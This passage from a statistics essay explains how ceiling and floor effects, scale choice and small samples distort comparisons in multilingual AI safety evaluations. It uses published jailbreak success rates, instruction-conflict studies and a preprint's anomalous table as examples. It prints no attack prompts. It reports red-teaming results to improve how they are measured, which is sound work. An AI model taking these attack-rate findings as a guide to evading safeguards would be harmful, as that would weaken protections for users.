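The last column is Cohen's d, which divides the change by the standard deviation of the ratings, pooled over both arms. It shrinks much more slowly than the change itself because the cap also reduces that standard deviation. *Adult Lifespan Cognitive Variability in the Cross-Sectional Cam-CAN Cohort* illustrates this with simulated test scores capped at 33. The cap made the average too low and distorted the variance even more, but it affected the median less.

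A standardised effect can even grow near a limit, depending on which standard deviation the evaluator uses. If the latent average improves from 4 to 5 and then falls back to 4, the average rating changes by 0.68 each time. Many evaluators divide this change by the standard deviation at baseline, which is 0.87 for the improvement and 0.58 for the deterioration. The improvement therefore has a standardised size of 0.79 and the deterioration 1.17, although both are changes of 1 on the latent scale. Evaluators should also report the change in original units and state which standard deviation they used.

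### Confidence intervals near 0 and 100%

The ordinary 95% interval for a rate is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Miller recommends intervals of this kind, which rely on the average of many independent observations approximately following a normal curve (the central limit theorem). The approximation becomes inaccurate near 0% or 100%. If a model refuses 99 of 100 prompts, the interval runs from 97.0% to 101.0%, though a rate can't exceed 100%. If it refuses all 100, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the model is certain never to fail.

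Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated evaluations with true success rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time on average, but they perform much worse near 0% and 100%. If the true failure rate is 1%, about 37% of tests with 100 independent answers will show no failures, and the interval in those tests will contain only 0%. The 95% interval therefore contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

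Bowyer and colleagues give no minimum number of questions above which the ordinary interval is safe to use. Near a limit, the number of failures is a better guide than the number of answers. An evaluation with 3,000 answers but only two failures gives very little information about how often the model fails.

If a model has no failures in n independent answers, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3/n on its true failure rate, with 95% confidence. The bound is the failure rate p that would leave a 5% chance of seeing no failures, so it solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, and the solution is close to 3/n. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 safe answers. If a model has no failures in 100 answers both before and after an intervention, the evaluator can't conclude that the intervention did nothing, because the failure rate could have fallen from 2% to almost zero.

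Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval for a single rate. The Wilson interval uses the variation expected at each candidate rate instead of at the observed one. It runs from 94.6% to 99.8% for 99 refusals out of 100, and from 96.3% to 100% for 100 out of 100. The Bayesian interval starts by treating all rates as equally likely and updates on the results. For S safe answers out of N, it is the middle 95% of a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + N − S.

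The Bayesian method can also compare two arms. The evaluator draws many plausible rates for each arm from its Beta distribution and subtracts one set from the other. If refusals rise from 99 to 100 out of 100, the probability that the true refusal rate has risen is about 75%. This is weak evidence of improvement, so it would be wrong to report either a clear improvement or no effect.

This calculation treats the two arms as separate samples. If both arms use the same prompts, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a version that accounts for the pairing, though they consider the simpler one a reasonable alternative. Of the methods they tested for groups of related questions, only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every sample size.

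### Whether a limit can reverse the sign

A limit can shrink a real improvement of 18 points to 1, but it can't turn it into a decline on a single score that never falls as the latent value rises. If the intervention raises the latent value by the same amount for every answer, each answer's expected score rises or, at a hard cap, stays the same. The average therefore can't fall, though its change can be arbitrarily close to zero.

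The observed change can still have the wrong sign, because noise can easily outweigh a shrunken effect. Suppose the true change is −0.05 and the standard error is 0.4. About 45% of estimates will be positive, because the true change is only an eighth of a standard error below zero. If the true change were −0.5 with the same standard error, only 11% would be positive.

A real improvement near the ceiling also has a good chance of leaving the observed rate unchanged. If an intervention raises the log-odds of refusal by one unit and each arm has 100 independent answers, the observed refusal rate falls in about 3 of every 10,000 tests when the baseline is 50%. With a baseline of 99%, it rises in 51% of tests, stays the same in 36% and falls in 13%. A small fall in one language near the ceiling is therefore little reason to think the intervention backfired there.

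A limit can reverse the measured direction of even a true change if the conditions above do not hold. This can happen when the intervention changes the spread of the latent values as well as their average. Suppose a safety prompt makes a model slightly better on average but less consistent, raising the latent average from 4 to 4.1 and the latent standard deviation from 1 to 1.5. On the rating scale with a maximum of 5, the average rating falls from 3.92 to 3.85 because the cap cuts off the extra high scores but leaves the extra low ones in place.

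The fall is a real loss if a 5 means that an answer is completely safe, but it is misleading if the scale is too short. Comparing the number of ratings in the lowest grades before and after the intervention would show how the spread changed.

A composite score can also move in the wrong direction if one of its parts is stuck at a limit while another changes. Suppose a composite adds a count of abusive words to a measure of monologue, both standardised, with higher values meaning worse behaviour. In every language, the intervention reduces the tendency to abuse, which would normally lower the count by 0.5, and increases monologue by 0.2. Where the count can fall by the full 0.5, the composite changes by −0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3, an improvement. Where the count is already at its floor, the composite changes by 0 + 0.2 = +0.2, a deterioration, despite the same change in behaviour. The composite worsens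 whenever the count has less than 0.2 left to fall.

### Statistical tests under a ceiling

A statistical test does not correct for this by itself. Wang and Li cite a review of psychology and education research in which more than 57% of the articles that used t-tests treated capped scores as true scores. They also cite simulations in which ceilings raised the false positive rate of t-tests above the significance level.

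Šimkovic and colleagues simulated two groups of 50 scores with a constant difference on the latent scale and moved both groups gradually towards a limit, repeating each setting 10,000 times. For ratings in ordered grades, the observed difference shrank towards zero and its confidence interval narrowed. The estimate therefore looked more precise as its error grew, which the researchers consider the worst possible outcome. An equivalence test and a Bayesian t-test, both of which can support a finding of "no difference", came to support that finding at both the ceiling and the floor.

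Equivalence tests are particularly risky in safety evaluations. An evaluator might decide in advance that any change smaller than 2 points is negligible. In a language with a baseline of 99%, every possible improvement would then count as negligible, even one that eliminates all remaining failures. Setting the margin in log-odds would avoid this but would require many more answers.

The limits affected every test in the simulations, but some less than others. On scores that counted successes out of seven, a rank-based test detected the difference up to 25 percentage points more often than a t-test on log-odds. A trimmed t-test, which discards the highest and lowest scores, detected it up to 50 points less often than the rank-based test, so removing extreme scores is a poor way to deal with a ceiling.

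Šimkovic and colleagues also examined the dispute over cleanliness and moral judgment themselves. They simulated ratings with the effect found in the original study, raised the ceiling effect step by step, and estimated the effect with two models that allow for limits. At the ceiling levels seen in the replication, one model's estimates remained clearly different from zero for all six moral dilemmas, and the other's for five. Here too, the ceiling was probably too mild to hide the effect.

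### A case with ten games per language

*The Shibboleth Effect* (Mehmetcik, 2026) shows the effect of a ceiling in a study with a small sample. Six language models played states and an international council in an invented maritime crisis, ten times in English and ten times in Turkish. A judge model rated their statements from 0 to 1 for coercive rhetoric and for willingness to make concessions. Each model's average over a game counted as one observation, so every comparison had ten observations per language.

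Mehmetcik measured effects with Cliff's delta, which is calculated by comparing every Turkish game with every English game. It equals the share of pairs in which the Turkish score is higher minus the share in which it is lower. Mehmetcik ran 12 tests, corrected for multiple testing, and estimated the power of each comparison by simulation. The power was about 55% for a delta of 0.60 and about 88% for 0.80. It was only about 40% for the delta of 0.86 observed in DeepSeek-R1, because a ceiling had compressed the English scores.

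GPT-4o's rating for coercive rhetoric was 0.505 in English and 0.520 in Turkish, a delta of 0.13. With ten games per language, the chance of detecting an effect of that size was about 1%. Mehmetcik therefore calls this and the other non-significant results inconclusive rather than evidence that language made no difference. Running 25 to 30 games per language would give a much better chance of detecting medium-sized effects.

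DeepSeek-R1 was less coercive in Turkish, averaging 0.755 compared with 0.870 in English. In English, 42% of its single-round ratings were at the maximum. If some of those statements were more coercive than the scale could record, the true difference was larger than the observed one. As explained above, the ceiling alone cannot have produced the lower Turkish average if the two languages differ only by a uniform shift.

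The statistical support for this result is weaker than Mehmetcik claims. Mehmetcik reports that it survived the Holm correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11 and the third with 0.05/10, or 0.005. DeepSeek-R1's p-value, the third smallest, is reported as 0.006, so it narrowly fails. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fall in coercive rhetoric has a p-value of 0.005, which also misses its threshold of about 0.0045 unless it was rounded up from a slightly smaller value. Only Llama 4's increase, with a p-value of 0.002, clearly passes.

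The audit also contains a floor. Gemini's concession rating averaged 0.040 in English and fell to zero in all ten Turkish games. This was the largest fall the scale could record, yet the p-value was still 0.078. We can't tell from the rating how much further the model's willingness to make concessions fell.

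## Compare groups of languages that start from different baselines

An intervention that has the same effect on two groups of languages can change their scores by very different amounts. Suppose the harmful-response rate is 30% in one group and 3% in the other, and the intervention lowers both by one log-odds unit.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful-response rate before | 30% | 3% |
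| Harmful-response rate after | 13.6% | 1.1% |
| Fall in percentage points | 16.4 | 1.9 |
| Relative reduction | 54.6% | 62.5% |
| Fall in log-odds | 1 | 1 |

Group 1 gains about nine times as much as group 2 in percentage points, but group 2 gains slightly more as a share of its original harmful responses, and the two gain equally in log-odds. All three comparisons are correct. Neither group has reached its floor; the gains in percentage points differ because the logistic curve is flatter at 3% than at 30%.

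The relative comparison also depends on whether the evaluator counts harmful or safe responses. The share of safe responses rises from 70% to 86.4% in group 1, a relative gain of 23%, and from 97% to 98.9% in group 2, a relative gain of 2%. Group 1 therefore improves more by this measure, although group 2 improves more when the evaluator counts harmful responses. Log-odds avoid this problem because swapping "harmful" for "safe" changes only the sign of the difference.

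### Which differences depend on the scale

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, explained the problem to memory researchers, who measure how often people recall something but want to know how much information memory still holds. If recall drops further in one condition than in another, they tend to conclude that people forget faster in that condition. Loftus drew four possible curves linking stored information to recall. The conclusion held under two of them, the rates of forgetting were equal under one, and the order reversed under the other. Researchers could not tell from recall alone which curve was right.

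Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, call an interaction "removable" if some change of scale that keeps the scores in order would make it disappear. In their example of a 100 km drive, the same 10 km/h increase saves 30 minutes when the driver speeds up from 40 to 50 km/h, but only about 14 minutes from 60 to 70 km/h. They regard ceiling and floor effects as one symptom of this wider problem, and they construct another example with reaction times that are not near any obvious limit. An evaluator who has ruled out a ceiling or floor effect therefore still has to consider the scale.

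If an intervention reduces harm in one group of languages and increases it in another, changing the scale cannot remove that reversal as long as the new scale keeps the scores in the same order.

Both situations occur in the results of Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *XL-SafetyBench*. They wrote 450 jailbreak prompts for each of ten countries, in the country's main language and about local matters such as fraud involving South Korean housing deposits. These are some of the attack success rates:

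| Model | United States (English) | United Arab Emirates (Arabic) | Spain (Spanish) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 40.4% | 63.8% | 50.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.0% | 21.1% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.1% | 26.2% | 48.2% |

GPT-5.4's rate is 23.4 percentage points higher on the Emirati prompts than on the American ones, and Claude's is 17.1 points higher, so GPT-5.4 has the bigger gap in percentage points. In log-odds, Claude's gap is about twice as big, at 1.86 compared with 0.96 for GPT-5.4. The interaction between model and country is therefore removable, meaning that some monotonic rescaling of the rates would make the two gaps equal.

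GPT-5.4 fails more often on the Emirati prompts than on the Spanish ones, and Grok does the opposite. This is a crossover interaction, but a line graph can hide it. If the two countries are along the bottom and each model has a line, Grok's line stays below GPT-5.4's. If the models are along the bottom and each country has a line, the lines cross. Loftus counts an interaction as a crossover if the lines meet in either graph, so evaluators should draw both.

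Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, give a rule that needs no graph. With two groups and two conditions, the smallest effect is always uninterpretable. In the example at the start of this section, the groups differ by 19.7 points on average, and the intervention lowers the rate by 9.1 points on average. The interaction, calculated as half the difference between the two groups' falls, is 7.3 points. Because it is the smallest of the three effects, a change of scale can remove it.

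Scores of exactly 0 or 100% are an exception to Loftus's rules, which assume that none of the true rates is 0 or 100%. Suppose group 2 had no harmful responses before or after the intervention. No change of scale can make two equal scores unequal, so the difference from group 1 would look impossible to remove, even though the floor may be hiding a real improvement in group 2.

An evaluator who tests an intervention at several strengths can run a stricter check. The table below uses invented figures from Loftus, relabelled as refusal rates.

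| Language | No safety prompt | Short safety prompt | Full safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10% | 35% | 55% |
| Q | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| R | 50% | 70% | 90% |

Nothing crosses here. Each language improves at every step, and the order of the languages never changes. Yet no scale can make the prompts equally effective in all three languages. Suppose such a scale existed:

- R with the short prompt beats Q with the full prompt (70% against 65%), so R's lead over Q is larger than the extra benefit of the full prompt over the short one.
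- Q with no prompt beats P with the short prompt (45% against 35%), so Q's lead over P is larger than the benefit of the short prompt.
- Adding these together, R's lead over P must be larger than the whole benefit of the full prompt. R with no prompt should then beat P with the full prompt, but it scores 50% against P's 55%.

Measurement theorists call this a failure of double cancellation. It shows that the prompts really do affect the languages differently, whatever the scale.

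Loftus warns that, because of noise, a sample can show a crossover that does not exist in the population. To claim that an intervention helps one group and harms another, an evaluator should estimate each effect separately and show that both confidence intervals exclude zero. If the languages differ by degree, such as in the amount of training text, *Distinguishing Ordinal and Disordinal Interactions* describes a regression that estimates where the lines cross, with a confidence interval for that point. If the interval extends beyond the range of the languages tested, the reversal remains in doubt.

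Changing the scale can reverse the direction of an average change. Suppose one model's harmful-response rate rises from 5% to 8% and another's falls from 60% to 56%. The average rate falls by half a percentage point, but the average log-odds rise by 0.17.

### Where "safe" begins

Labelling answers as safe or unsafe also requires choosing a cut-off. Suppose the safety of answers follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each of two groups of languages. Group B averages 1 unit higher than group A, and an intervention raises both averages by 0.5. The table shows the percentage of safe answers in each group before and after the intervention, for three cut-offs.

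| Cut-off for "safe" | Group A | Group B | Gap before (points) | Gap after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (−0.5) | 69.1% → 84.1% | 93.3% → 97.7% | 24.2 | 13.6 |
| Middle (0.75) | 22.7% → 40.1% | 59.9% → 77.3% | 37.2 | 37.2 |
| Strict (2) | 2.3% → 6.7% | 15.9% → 30.9% | 13.6 | 24.2 |

The intervention appears to close almost half the gap between the groups under the lenient cut-off and to widen it by more than three quarters under the strict one, although the underlying distance between the groups stays at 1 unit. The same problem arises when schools report the share of pupils above a pass mark.

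Evaluators who have kept the original grades can test for this by moving the cut-off. Zhang and colleagues, for example, could recalculate their rates counting only the top grade as safe. Choi and colleagues, who count an attack as successful even if the model gives only partial or indirect guidance, could count only direct harm. If the gap narrows with one cut-off and widens with another, reporting only that the intervention narrowed it would be misleading.

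A cut-off is less arbitrary when it falls in a gap between two clusters of scores, because moving it slightly then relabels few answers. In *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs*, Moon, Hwang and Jung (2026) gave models conflicting instructions and checked which ones they followed. In one task, the model was supposed to translate a passage into Korean and ignore a request to answer a question about it. The researchers first looked at the scores from an automatic measure of overlap with a reference translation, and found one cluster near zero and another clearly higher. They then counted the translation as done if its score reached 0.15. The output was always in Korean, so the cut-off also meant the same thing whichever language the passage was in.

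They dropped a different task, which tested whether attackers could extract a secret system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). That task also relied on text overlap, but across six languages. Script, spacing and word forms affect overlap scores, so a single cut-off would have been stricter in some languages than in others.

### Choosing a scale

Percentage points are the right scale for estimating how much harm people will encounter. For every 10,000 harmful requests, the intervention in the opening example prevents about 1,640 harmful answers in group 1 and 190 in group 2. If both groups receive the same number of requests and the developer can protect only one, it should protect group 1. The fall in group 2 is small because there were only 300 harmful answers to prevent, so it doesn't need correcting.

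The number of harmful answers prevented also depends on the number of requests. If group 2 receives ten times as many, the intervention prevents about 1,880 harmful answers there, more than in group 1. Test rates also tend to overstate the risk in ordinary use, because jailbreak prompts are much more hostile than most of what people type.

Claims about mechanism or transfer need a latent scale, such as log-odds. Suppose the developer trained the model only in the languages of group 1 and wants to know how much of the effect carried over to group 2. Only about a ninth of it did when measured in percentage points, but all of it did in log-odds. Someone who treats the percentage-point figure as a measure of transfer might look for a nonexistent flaw in how the model handles group 2.

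Some published findings about transfer depend less on the choice of scale. Wu and Brandao (2026), in *AI Safety Lost in Translation*, trained small open models on safety data in English alone or in English and Italian. English-only training sometimes failed to make the models safer in Italian, and it made some of them worse. If a model becomes safer in English and less safe in Italian, no change of scale can remove that reversal. If it had improved in both languages but less in Italian, the finding would depend on the scale. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* concludes that English-only training is not enough to ensure safety in other languages. Plain rates are the right evidence for that conclusion because it concerns how safe the models are after training.

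Log-odds are only one possible latent scale. On a normal curve, the falls in the opening example are 0.57 units for group 1 and 0.40 for group 2, so group 1 appears to respond over 40% more strongly. With only one rate before and one after in each group, an evaluator cannot tell which curve is better. Evaluators should choose the scale before seeing the results, explain the choice, and report the raw rates so that readers can try another scale.

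The order of the calculations also matters. Suppose group 1 consists of two languages with rates of 10% and 50%. If each falls by one log-odds unit, the rates drop to 3.9% and 26.9%, and the group average drops from 30% to 15.4%. Converting only the group averages to log-odds gives a fall of 0.86. Converting each language's rate before averaging gives the correct fall of 1.

A latent scale can undo the compression near a limit without restoring the lost precision. With 500 independent answers before the intervention and 500 after, the 95% interval for the fall in log-odds runs from about 0.7 to 1.3 in group 1 and from about 0 to 2 in group 2. The evaluator could not tell whether the intervention had no effect in group 2, the same effect as in group 1, or twice that effect.

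International school tests have the same problem at the bottom of the scale. The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), the OECD's survey of 15-year-olds, compares countries whose attainment differs widely. Suppose a typical question is well matched to pupils in one country, who answer it correctly half the time, but is 3 log-odds units too hard for pupils in another. If both groups improve by one unit, the share of correct answers rises from 50% to 73% in the first country and from 5% to 12% in the second. PISA reports results on a latent scale that allows for this difference. But a question that is 3 units too hard gives less than a fifth as much information about a pupil as a well-matched one, so low-scoring countries need easier questions for their progress to show clearly.

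### A ceiling as the explanation for a missing effect

The main experiment by Moon and colleagues shows how to test a claim that a ceiling has hidden an effect. They tested 13 models from five families on conflicts between instructions from sources of different authority. A system prompt, for example, should take priority over a user's message, and a user's message over text returned by a software tool. The instructions were in English, German, Spanish, French, Hindi and Chinese. Twelve of the 13 models complied better with the higher-ranking instruction when the two instructions were in different languages. The average gain was 3 points. The change of language may help the model keep the instructions apart.

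The gain was much smaller in the GPT family. The table gives estimates that adjust for the languages, the task and other factors.

| Model family | Gain when the languages differ (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.28 | −0.34 to 0.89 |
| Llama | 2.02 | 1.40 to 2.65 |
| Claude | 2.30 | 1.55 to 3.05 |
| Qwen | 2.44 | 1.56 to 3.32 |
| Mistral | 4.80 | 4.06 to 5.54 |

Moon and colleagues suggest that GPT models had little room to improve because they already complied so well. This is plausible for GPT-5, which kept about 97% of its normal score when the instructions conflicted. But GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano kept about 88% and 82%, which left both with ample room for a gain of 2 or 3 points.

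However, a ceiling can shrink an effect well before it blocks it, so the amount of room left does not show whether the ceiling explains GPT's smaller effect. At the GPT models' levels of compliance, the logistic curve is on average about 40% as steep as at the Claude models' levels. An effect equal to Claude's in log-odds would therefore have raised GPT's compliance by about 0.9 points, which is at the edge of GPT's interval. An effect equal to Llama's would have added about 0.75 points, inside the interval, and one equal to Mistral's about 2 points, far outside it. These figures are rough because they treat the compliance score as a simple rate. They suggest that the ceiling could explain most of the difference in effect between GPT and Llama or Claude, but not the difference between GPT and Mistral.

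When the system prompt conflicted with the user's message, GPT-5 kept 96.2% of its normal score if both were in the same language and 93.4% if they were in different languages. A ceiling effect cannot explain this drop, because a lack of room to improve can only limit a gain.

The compliance score is the model's score with a conflict divided by its score without one, so its maximum depends on the baseline. A model that scores 98% without a conflict can reach a compliance score of about 102%. GPT-5-nano scored only 71.6% without a conflict in one Hindi setting, so it could have reached nearly 140%. Dividing by the baseline makes languages easier to compare in one respect, but it also gives their scores different maximums.

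Choi and colleagues compared attacks based on types of harm found everywhere with attacks based on types specific to one country. The country-specific attacks succeeded 1.5 percentage points more often against GPT-5.4 and 0.9 points more often against Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers similarly say that floor effects compress the differences for models as safe as Claude. In log-odds, Claude's increase is indeed larger, at 0.16 compared with 0.06. But with about 2,250 prompts in each set, the standard errors are about 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.7 for Claude. Neither increase is clearly different from zero, so there may be no effect to compress.

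### Regression to the mean

Languages with a high baseline can also appear to improve more just by chance. Suppose the true harmful-response rate is 10% in all eight languages of a test, and the evaluator collects 100 independent answers in each. Random variation gives the observed rates a standard deviation of 3 points. The four highest rates will average about 12.2% and the four lowest about 7.8%. If the evaluator repeats the test without any intervention, both groups of languages will average about 10%. The high-baseline group will seem to have improved by 2.2 points and the low-baseline group to have worsened by the same amount.

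This is regression to the mean: a score that was extreme partly by chance tends to be less extreme the next time. The calculation is short. Let a language's baseline be T + e₁ and its second score T + e₂, where T is the true rate and e₁ and e₂ are independent noise. If nothing has happened, the change is e₂ − e₁. The baseline contains e₁ with a plus sign and the change contains it with a minus sign, so the two correlate negatively. If both scores are equally noisy, the correlation is

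−√((1 − r)/2)

where r is the reliability of the baseline, the share of its variation that comes from real differences between languages. With a reliability of 0.8, the correlation is −0.32. With 0.5, it is −0.5. In the example above, where the languages do not really differ, it is −0.71.

On a plot, this can look like a floor effect, with harmful-response rates falling a lot in languages where they started high and barely falling where they started low. But noise can also make the low rates rise, as it did in the example, whereas a floor can only stop them from falling. If rates rise in many low-baseline languages, the evaluator should suspect noise or a real harmful effect before a floor effect.

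The simplest remedy is to run the baseline twice, using the first run to group the languages and the second to calculate the changes. In the example, both groups would average about 10% in the second run, and the false improvement would disappear. An even better method is to group languages by something that does not come from the test, such as their script or the amount of training text. Grouping them by the change itself guarantees a difference between the groups.

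Using the same prompts before and after also reduces regression to the mean, which comes only from variation that differs between runs. If a badly translated prompt makes a language look unusually safe, it will do so both times.

Some analysts plot the change against the average of the scores before and after the intervention instead of the baseline. This removes the built-in correlation when both scores are equally noisy. But an intervention that pushes rates towards zero also makes them less variable, so a floor can bring the correlation back.

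### How many languages the evidence comes from

When evaluators say that an intervention works less well in low-resource languages, they are usually making a claim about such languages in general, including untested ones. The sample size for that claim is the number of languages tested, regardless of how many answers the models produced in each.

Suppose the true effect of an intervention varies between languages with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the test measures each language's effect with a standard error of 2 points. With L languages in each of two groups, the standard error of the difference between the groups is

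√(2 × (5² + 2²)/L)

With four languages per group, the standard error of the difference between groups is 3.8 points, so the groups would have to differ by about 9 points to reach significance in an ordinary t-test. An unlimited number of runs would remove the variance between runs (2²) but not the variance between languages (5²), and would reduce the standard error only to 3.5. Testing 16 languages per group, with the same number of runs in each language, would halve the standard error from 3.8 to 1.9.

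The number of comparisons can be misleading too. Moon and colleagues used 78,894 test cases and found a gain from mixing languages in all 15 pairs of languages. But the pairs come from only six languages, so each language appears in five of them. If something about English or Hindi produced a gain, it would show up in five pairs.

Languages are not independent either. Spanish and French share an ancestor, a script and much of their vocabulary, so a model may handle them similarly. If the effects in four related languages have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, and the four languages provide about as much evidence as 1.6 independent ones. An evaluator can reduce this problem by choosing related languages from different groups, such as two from the same family with very different amounts of training text.

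Choi and colleagues report a split between European and non-European countries, but they compared too few languages to establish much from it. In this part of their study, they gave models everyday requests that contained a cultural mistake, such as a plan to throw away bread in Turkey, where people consider this disrespectful, and measured how often the models noticed the mistake. For seven countries, they compared requests in the local language with the same requests in English.

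On average, the language of the request made almost no difference. The models detected 47.48% of the mistakes in the local languages and 47.54% in English. But the results differed by country. The models did better in the local language for Spain, France and Germany, by 0.9 to 6.3 points, and better in English for Turkey, South Korea, India and Japan, by 1.3 to 4.2 points. To explain the better results in English, the researchers suggest that much of the detailed writing about non-European cultures is in English.

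The rates are far from any limit, and the effects are in opposite directions, so neither a ceiling nor the choice of scale is likely to explain the split. The comparison's weakness is that it covers only seven countries. Choi and colleagues report a p-value of 0.029 from Fisher's exact test, which here considers only the direction of each difference. There are 35 ways to choose three countries out of seven, so even a perfect split of three against four cannot produce a p-value below 1/35, or 0.029, however many requests the models answer.

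The result is also fragile. The smallest European difference, 0.9 points, is about nine of the roughly 1,000 answers that the ten models gave for that country in each language. If that difference had had the opposite sign, the p-value would have been 0.14. The study also has only one country per language, so the split could reflect the countries and the requests written for them as much as the languages. Choi and colleagues call the pattern suggestive. More requests would show whether the small differences in these seven countries are real, but testing whether the pattern extends beyond them would require more countries.

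## Interpret a small positive change: the 16-language study

Several of these problems occur together in Fukui's March 2026 preprint, which includes three very small positive changes. It reports that a safety instruction made groups of AI agents behave worse in eight languages and better in eight others.

### The experiment

In each run, ten agents, all played by Llama 3.3 70B, talked in one language. Every agent had a fixed personality and background, such as a nurse or a former PE teacher. The group lived for seven days in a residential facility under an authority figure, and a script increased the pressure on them over 15 turns. The script began with house rules and forced political statements, moved on to demands for sexual disclosure and contact, and later required a vote on expelling someone into freezing weather. Each agent spoke once per turn, so a run produced 150 utterances.

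The intervention was a safety prefix, a text of about 200 tokens (words or parts of words) at the start of an agent's instructions. It told the agent to refuse to take part in coercion, to avoid sexually explicit content and to treat everyone with respect. In five conditions, Fukui gave the prefix to zero (P00), three (P30), five (P50), seven (P70) or all (P100) of the ten agents. Agents without the prefix relied only on the model's ordinary safety training.

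The prefix was always in English, even when the agents spoke Thai or Korean. Fukui chose this because developers usually write such instructions in English. But he concedes that a harmful change in another language could come from the language mismatch between the instruction and the conversation.

Fukui first ran only P00 and P100, with 15 runs planned for each language and condition. He then sorted the languages by whether CPI had risen or fallen, registered the two groups publicly, and ran the three intermediate doses. After he removed 26 duplicate pilot runs, 1,174 runs remained in total, but the change reported for any one language compares only about 15 runs with 15 others.

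### What the indices measure

Fukui calculated three measures for each run. The first is monologue, the share of utterances that contain private thoughts, which a program recognised by brackets or asterisks. The other two come from word lists in each language, one of sexual terms and one of protective terms. He standardised each measure and combined them into two indices:

CPI = z(monologue) + z(sexual) − z(protective)

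DI = z(monologue) + z(protective) − z(sexual)

Here z marks a standardised measure. CPI rises when agents retreat into private thought, use more sexual language and protect each other less. DI, the Dissociation Index, rises when agents talk protectively while also retreating into private thought. Fukui interprets a high score on either index as bad, so protective speech improves the CPI score but worsens the DI score.

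He used the averages and standard deviations from the first stage for every run in both stages. Because these norms are fixed, a CPI of 1 means the same thing in every language. A reader can also use them to work out the lowest value each part can take, which is given in the last column.

| Part | Average | Standard deviation | Lowest possible z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monologue (share of utterances) | 4.34% | 3.80 points | −1.14 |
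| Sexual words | 105.87 | 94.45 | −1.12 |
| Protective words | 222.16 | 113.73 | −1.95 |

The preprint defines the two word measures as shares of utterances, but an average of 222 in a run of 150 utterances can only be a count. CPI as a whole has no fixed floor or ceiling, because the protective words that lower it and the sexual words that raise it can both keep increasing. Anyone who claims that a language reached a limit on CPI therefore has to say which part of CPI reached it.

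### What a ceiling or a floor would imply

Among the eight languages in the CPI-up group, the preprint reports the largest rise in Dutch (+1.87) and the smallest in Thai (+0.31), Chinese (+0.28) and Korean (+0.15). Fukui writes that the three small rises potentially reflect ceiling or floor effects. He later says that Thai had little room to rise because its CPI was already about +2.48 without the prefix, and that Korean started very low, at about −3.02. He gives no separate argument for Chinese, whose baseline of −1.30 was close to the Spanish one of −1.18.

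The two limits would have opposite consequences. If the index hit a ceiling in Thai, the agents got worse by more than it could record. Thai would still belong in the CPI-up group, but its true change would be larger than the one reported.

A floor effect in Korean would mean that the prefix improved behaviour but the index could not show it. The true change would then be negative, and Korean would belong in the other group. Of the two suggestions, only this one, if correct, would move a language out of the CPI-up group.

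A composite can rise despite an improvement if one part is already at its floor while another rises. The preprint does not list the separate parts by language, which we would need to tell whether this happened in Korean. Readers can partly recover them from its supplementary table of average CPI and DI, but that table has a problem too.

### The printed changes do not match the averages

The supplementary table gives each language's average CPI at each dose and the change in CPI, defined as CPI at P100 minus CPI at P00. The last column below shows this difference, calculated from the supplementary table's averages.

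| Language | CPI at P00 | CPI at P100 | Change as printed | P100 minus P00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | −0.001 | +0.192 | +1.87 | +0.19 |
| Italian | −0.370 | −0.358 | +1.52 | +0.01 |
| French | −0.545 | −0.104 | +1.23 | +0.44 |
| Japanese | +0.213 | +0.426 | +0.77 | +0.21 |
| Arabic | +1.863 | +1.979 | +0.69 | +0.12 |
| Thai | +2.480 | +2.530 | +0.31 | +0.05 |
| Chinese | −1.298 | −0.966 | +0.28 | +0.33 |
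| Korean | −3.019 | −2.845 | +0.15 | +0.17 |
| Portuguese | −0.167 | −0.395 | −0.32 | −0.23 |
| Spanish | −1.177 | −2.213 | −0.39 | −1.04 |
| Polish | +1.286 | +0.776 | −0.47 | −0.51 |
| German | +0.416 | +0.069 | −0.58 | −0.35 |
| Swedish | +0.714 | +0.581 | −0.72 | −0.13 |
| Turkish | +1.105 | +0.840 | −1.64 | −0.27 |
| Russian | +0.411 | −0.283 | −1.83 | −0.69 |
| English | −0.772 | −1.805 | −2.49 | −1.03 |

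All 16 changes have the same direction in both columns, so every language stays in its group. But the sizes differ greatly; the Italian change is +1.52 in one column and +0.01 in the other.

No simple conversion connects the printed changes to the subtracted ones. The printed change is about 0.4 times the subtracted change for Spanish, but more than 100 times for Italian. Dividing each subtracted change by the standard deviation of scores in its language would not explain this either, because the Italian standard deviation would have to be about 0.008. In a two-language experiment in the same preprint, the standard deviations of CPI ranged from about 1 to 2.2.

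Two of the numbers in the 16-language table may come from that experiment. English CPI fell from +1.270 to −1.218 in the experiment, a change of −2.49, which matches the table's English value. The Japanese effect was 0.771 standard deviations, and the table's Japanese value is +0.77. These matches could be coincidences, and they don't explain the other 14 values.

The averages look more trustworthy than the printed changes because they are consistent with other results in the preprint. The subtracted changes have a mean of +0.191 in the CPI-up group and −0.531 in the CPI-down group, which exactly match the figures in Fukui's breakdown of CPI by component. The printed changes have means of about +0.85 and −1.05. Fukui also reports that the groups differ by 2.663 standard deviations. The subtracted changes reproduce that number to three decimal places, while the printed ones give 2.62. Straight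 lines through each group's averages at the five doses have slopes of +0.20 for CPI-up and −0.49 for CPI-down, which also match the slopes he reports.

So his main group statistics seem to come from the averages. The error, whatever caused it, probably affects only the column of changes and the text that quotes those changes. That text includes the passage about ceiling and floor effects and the statement that Dutch, Italian and French showed the largest harmful changes.

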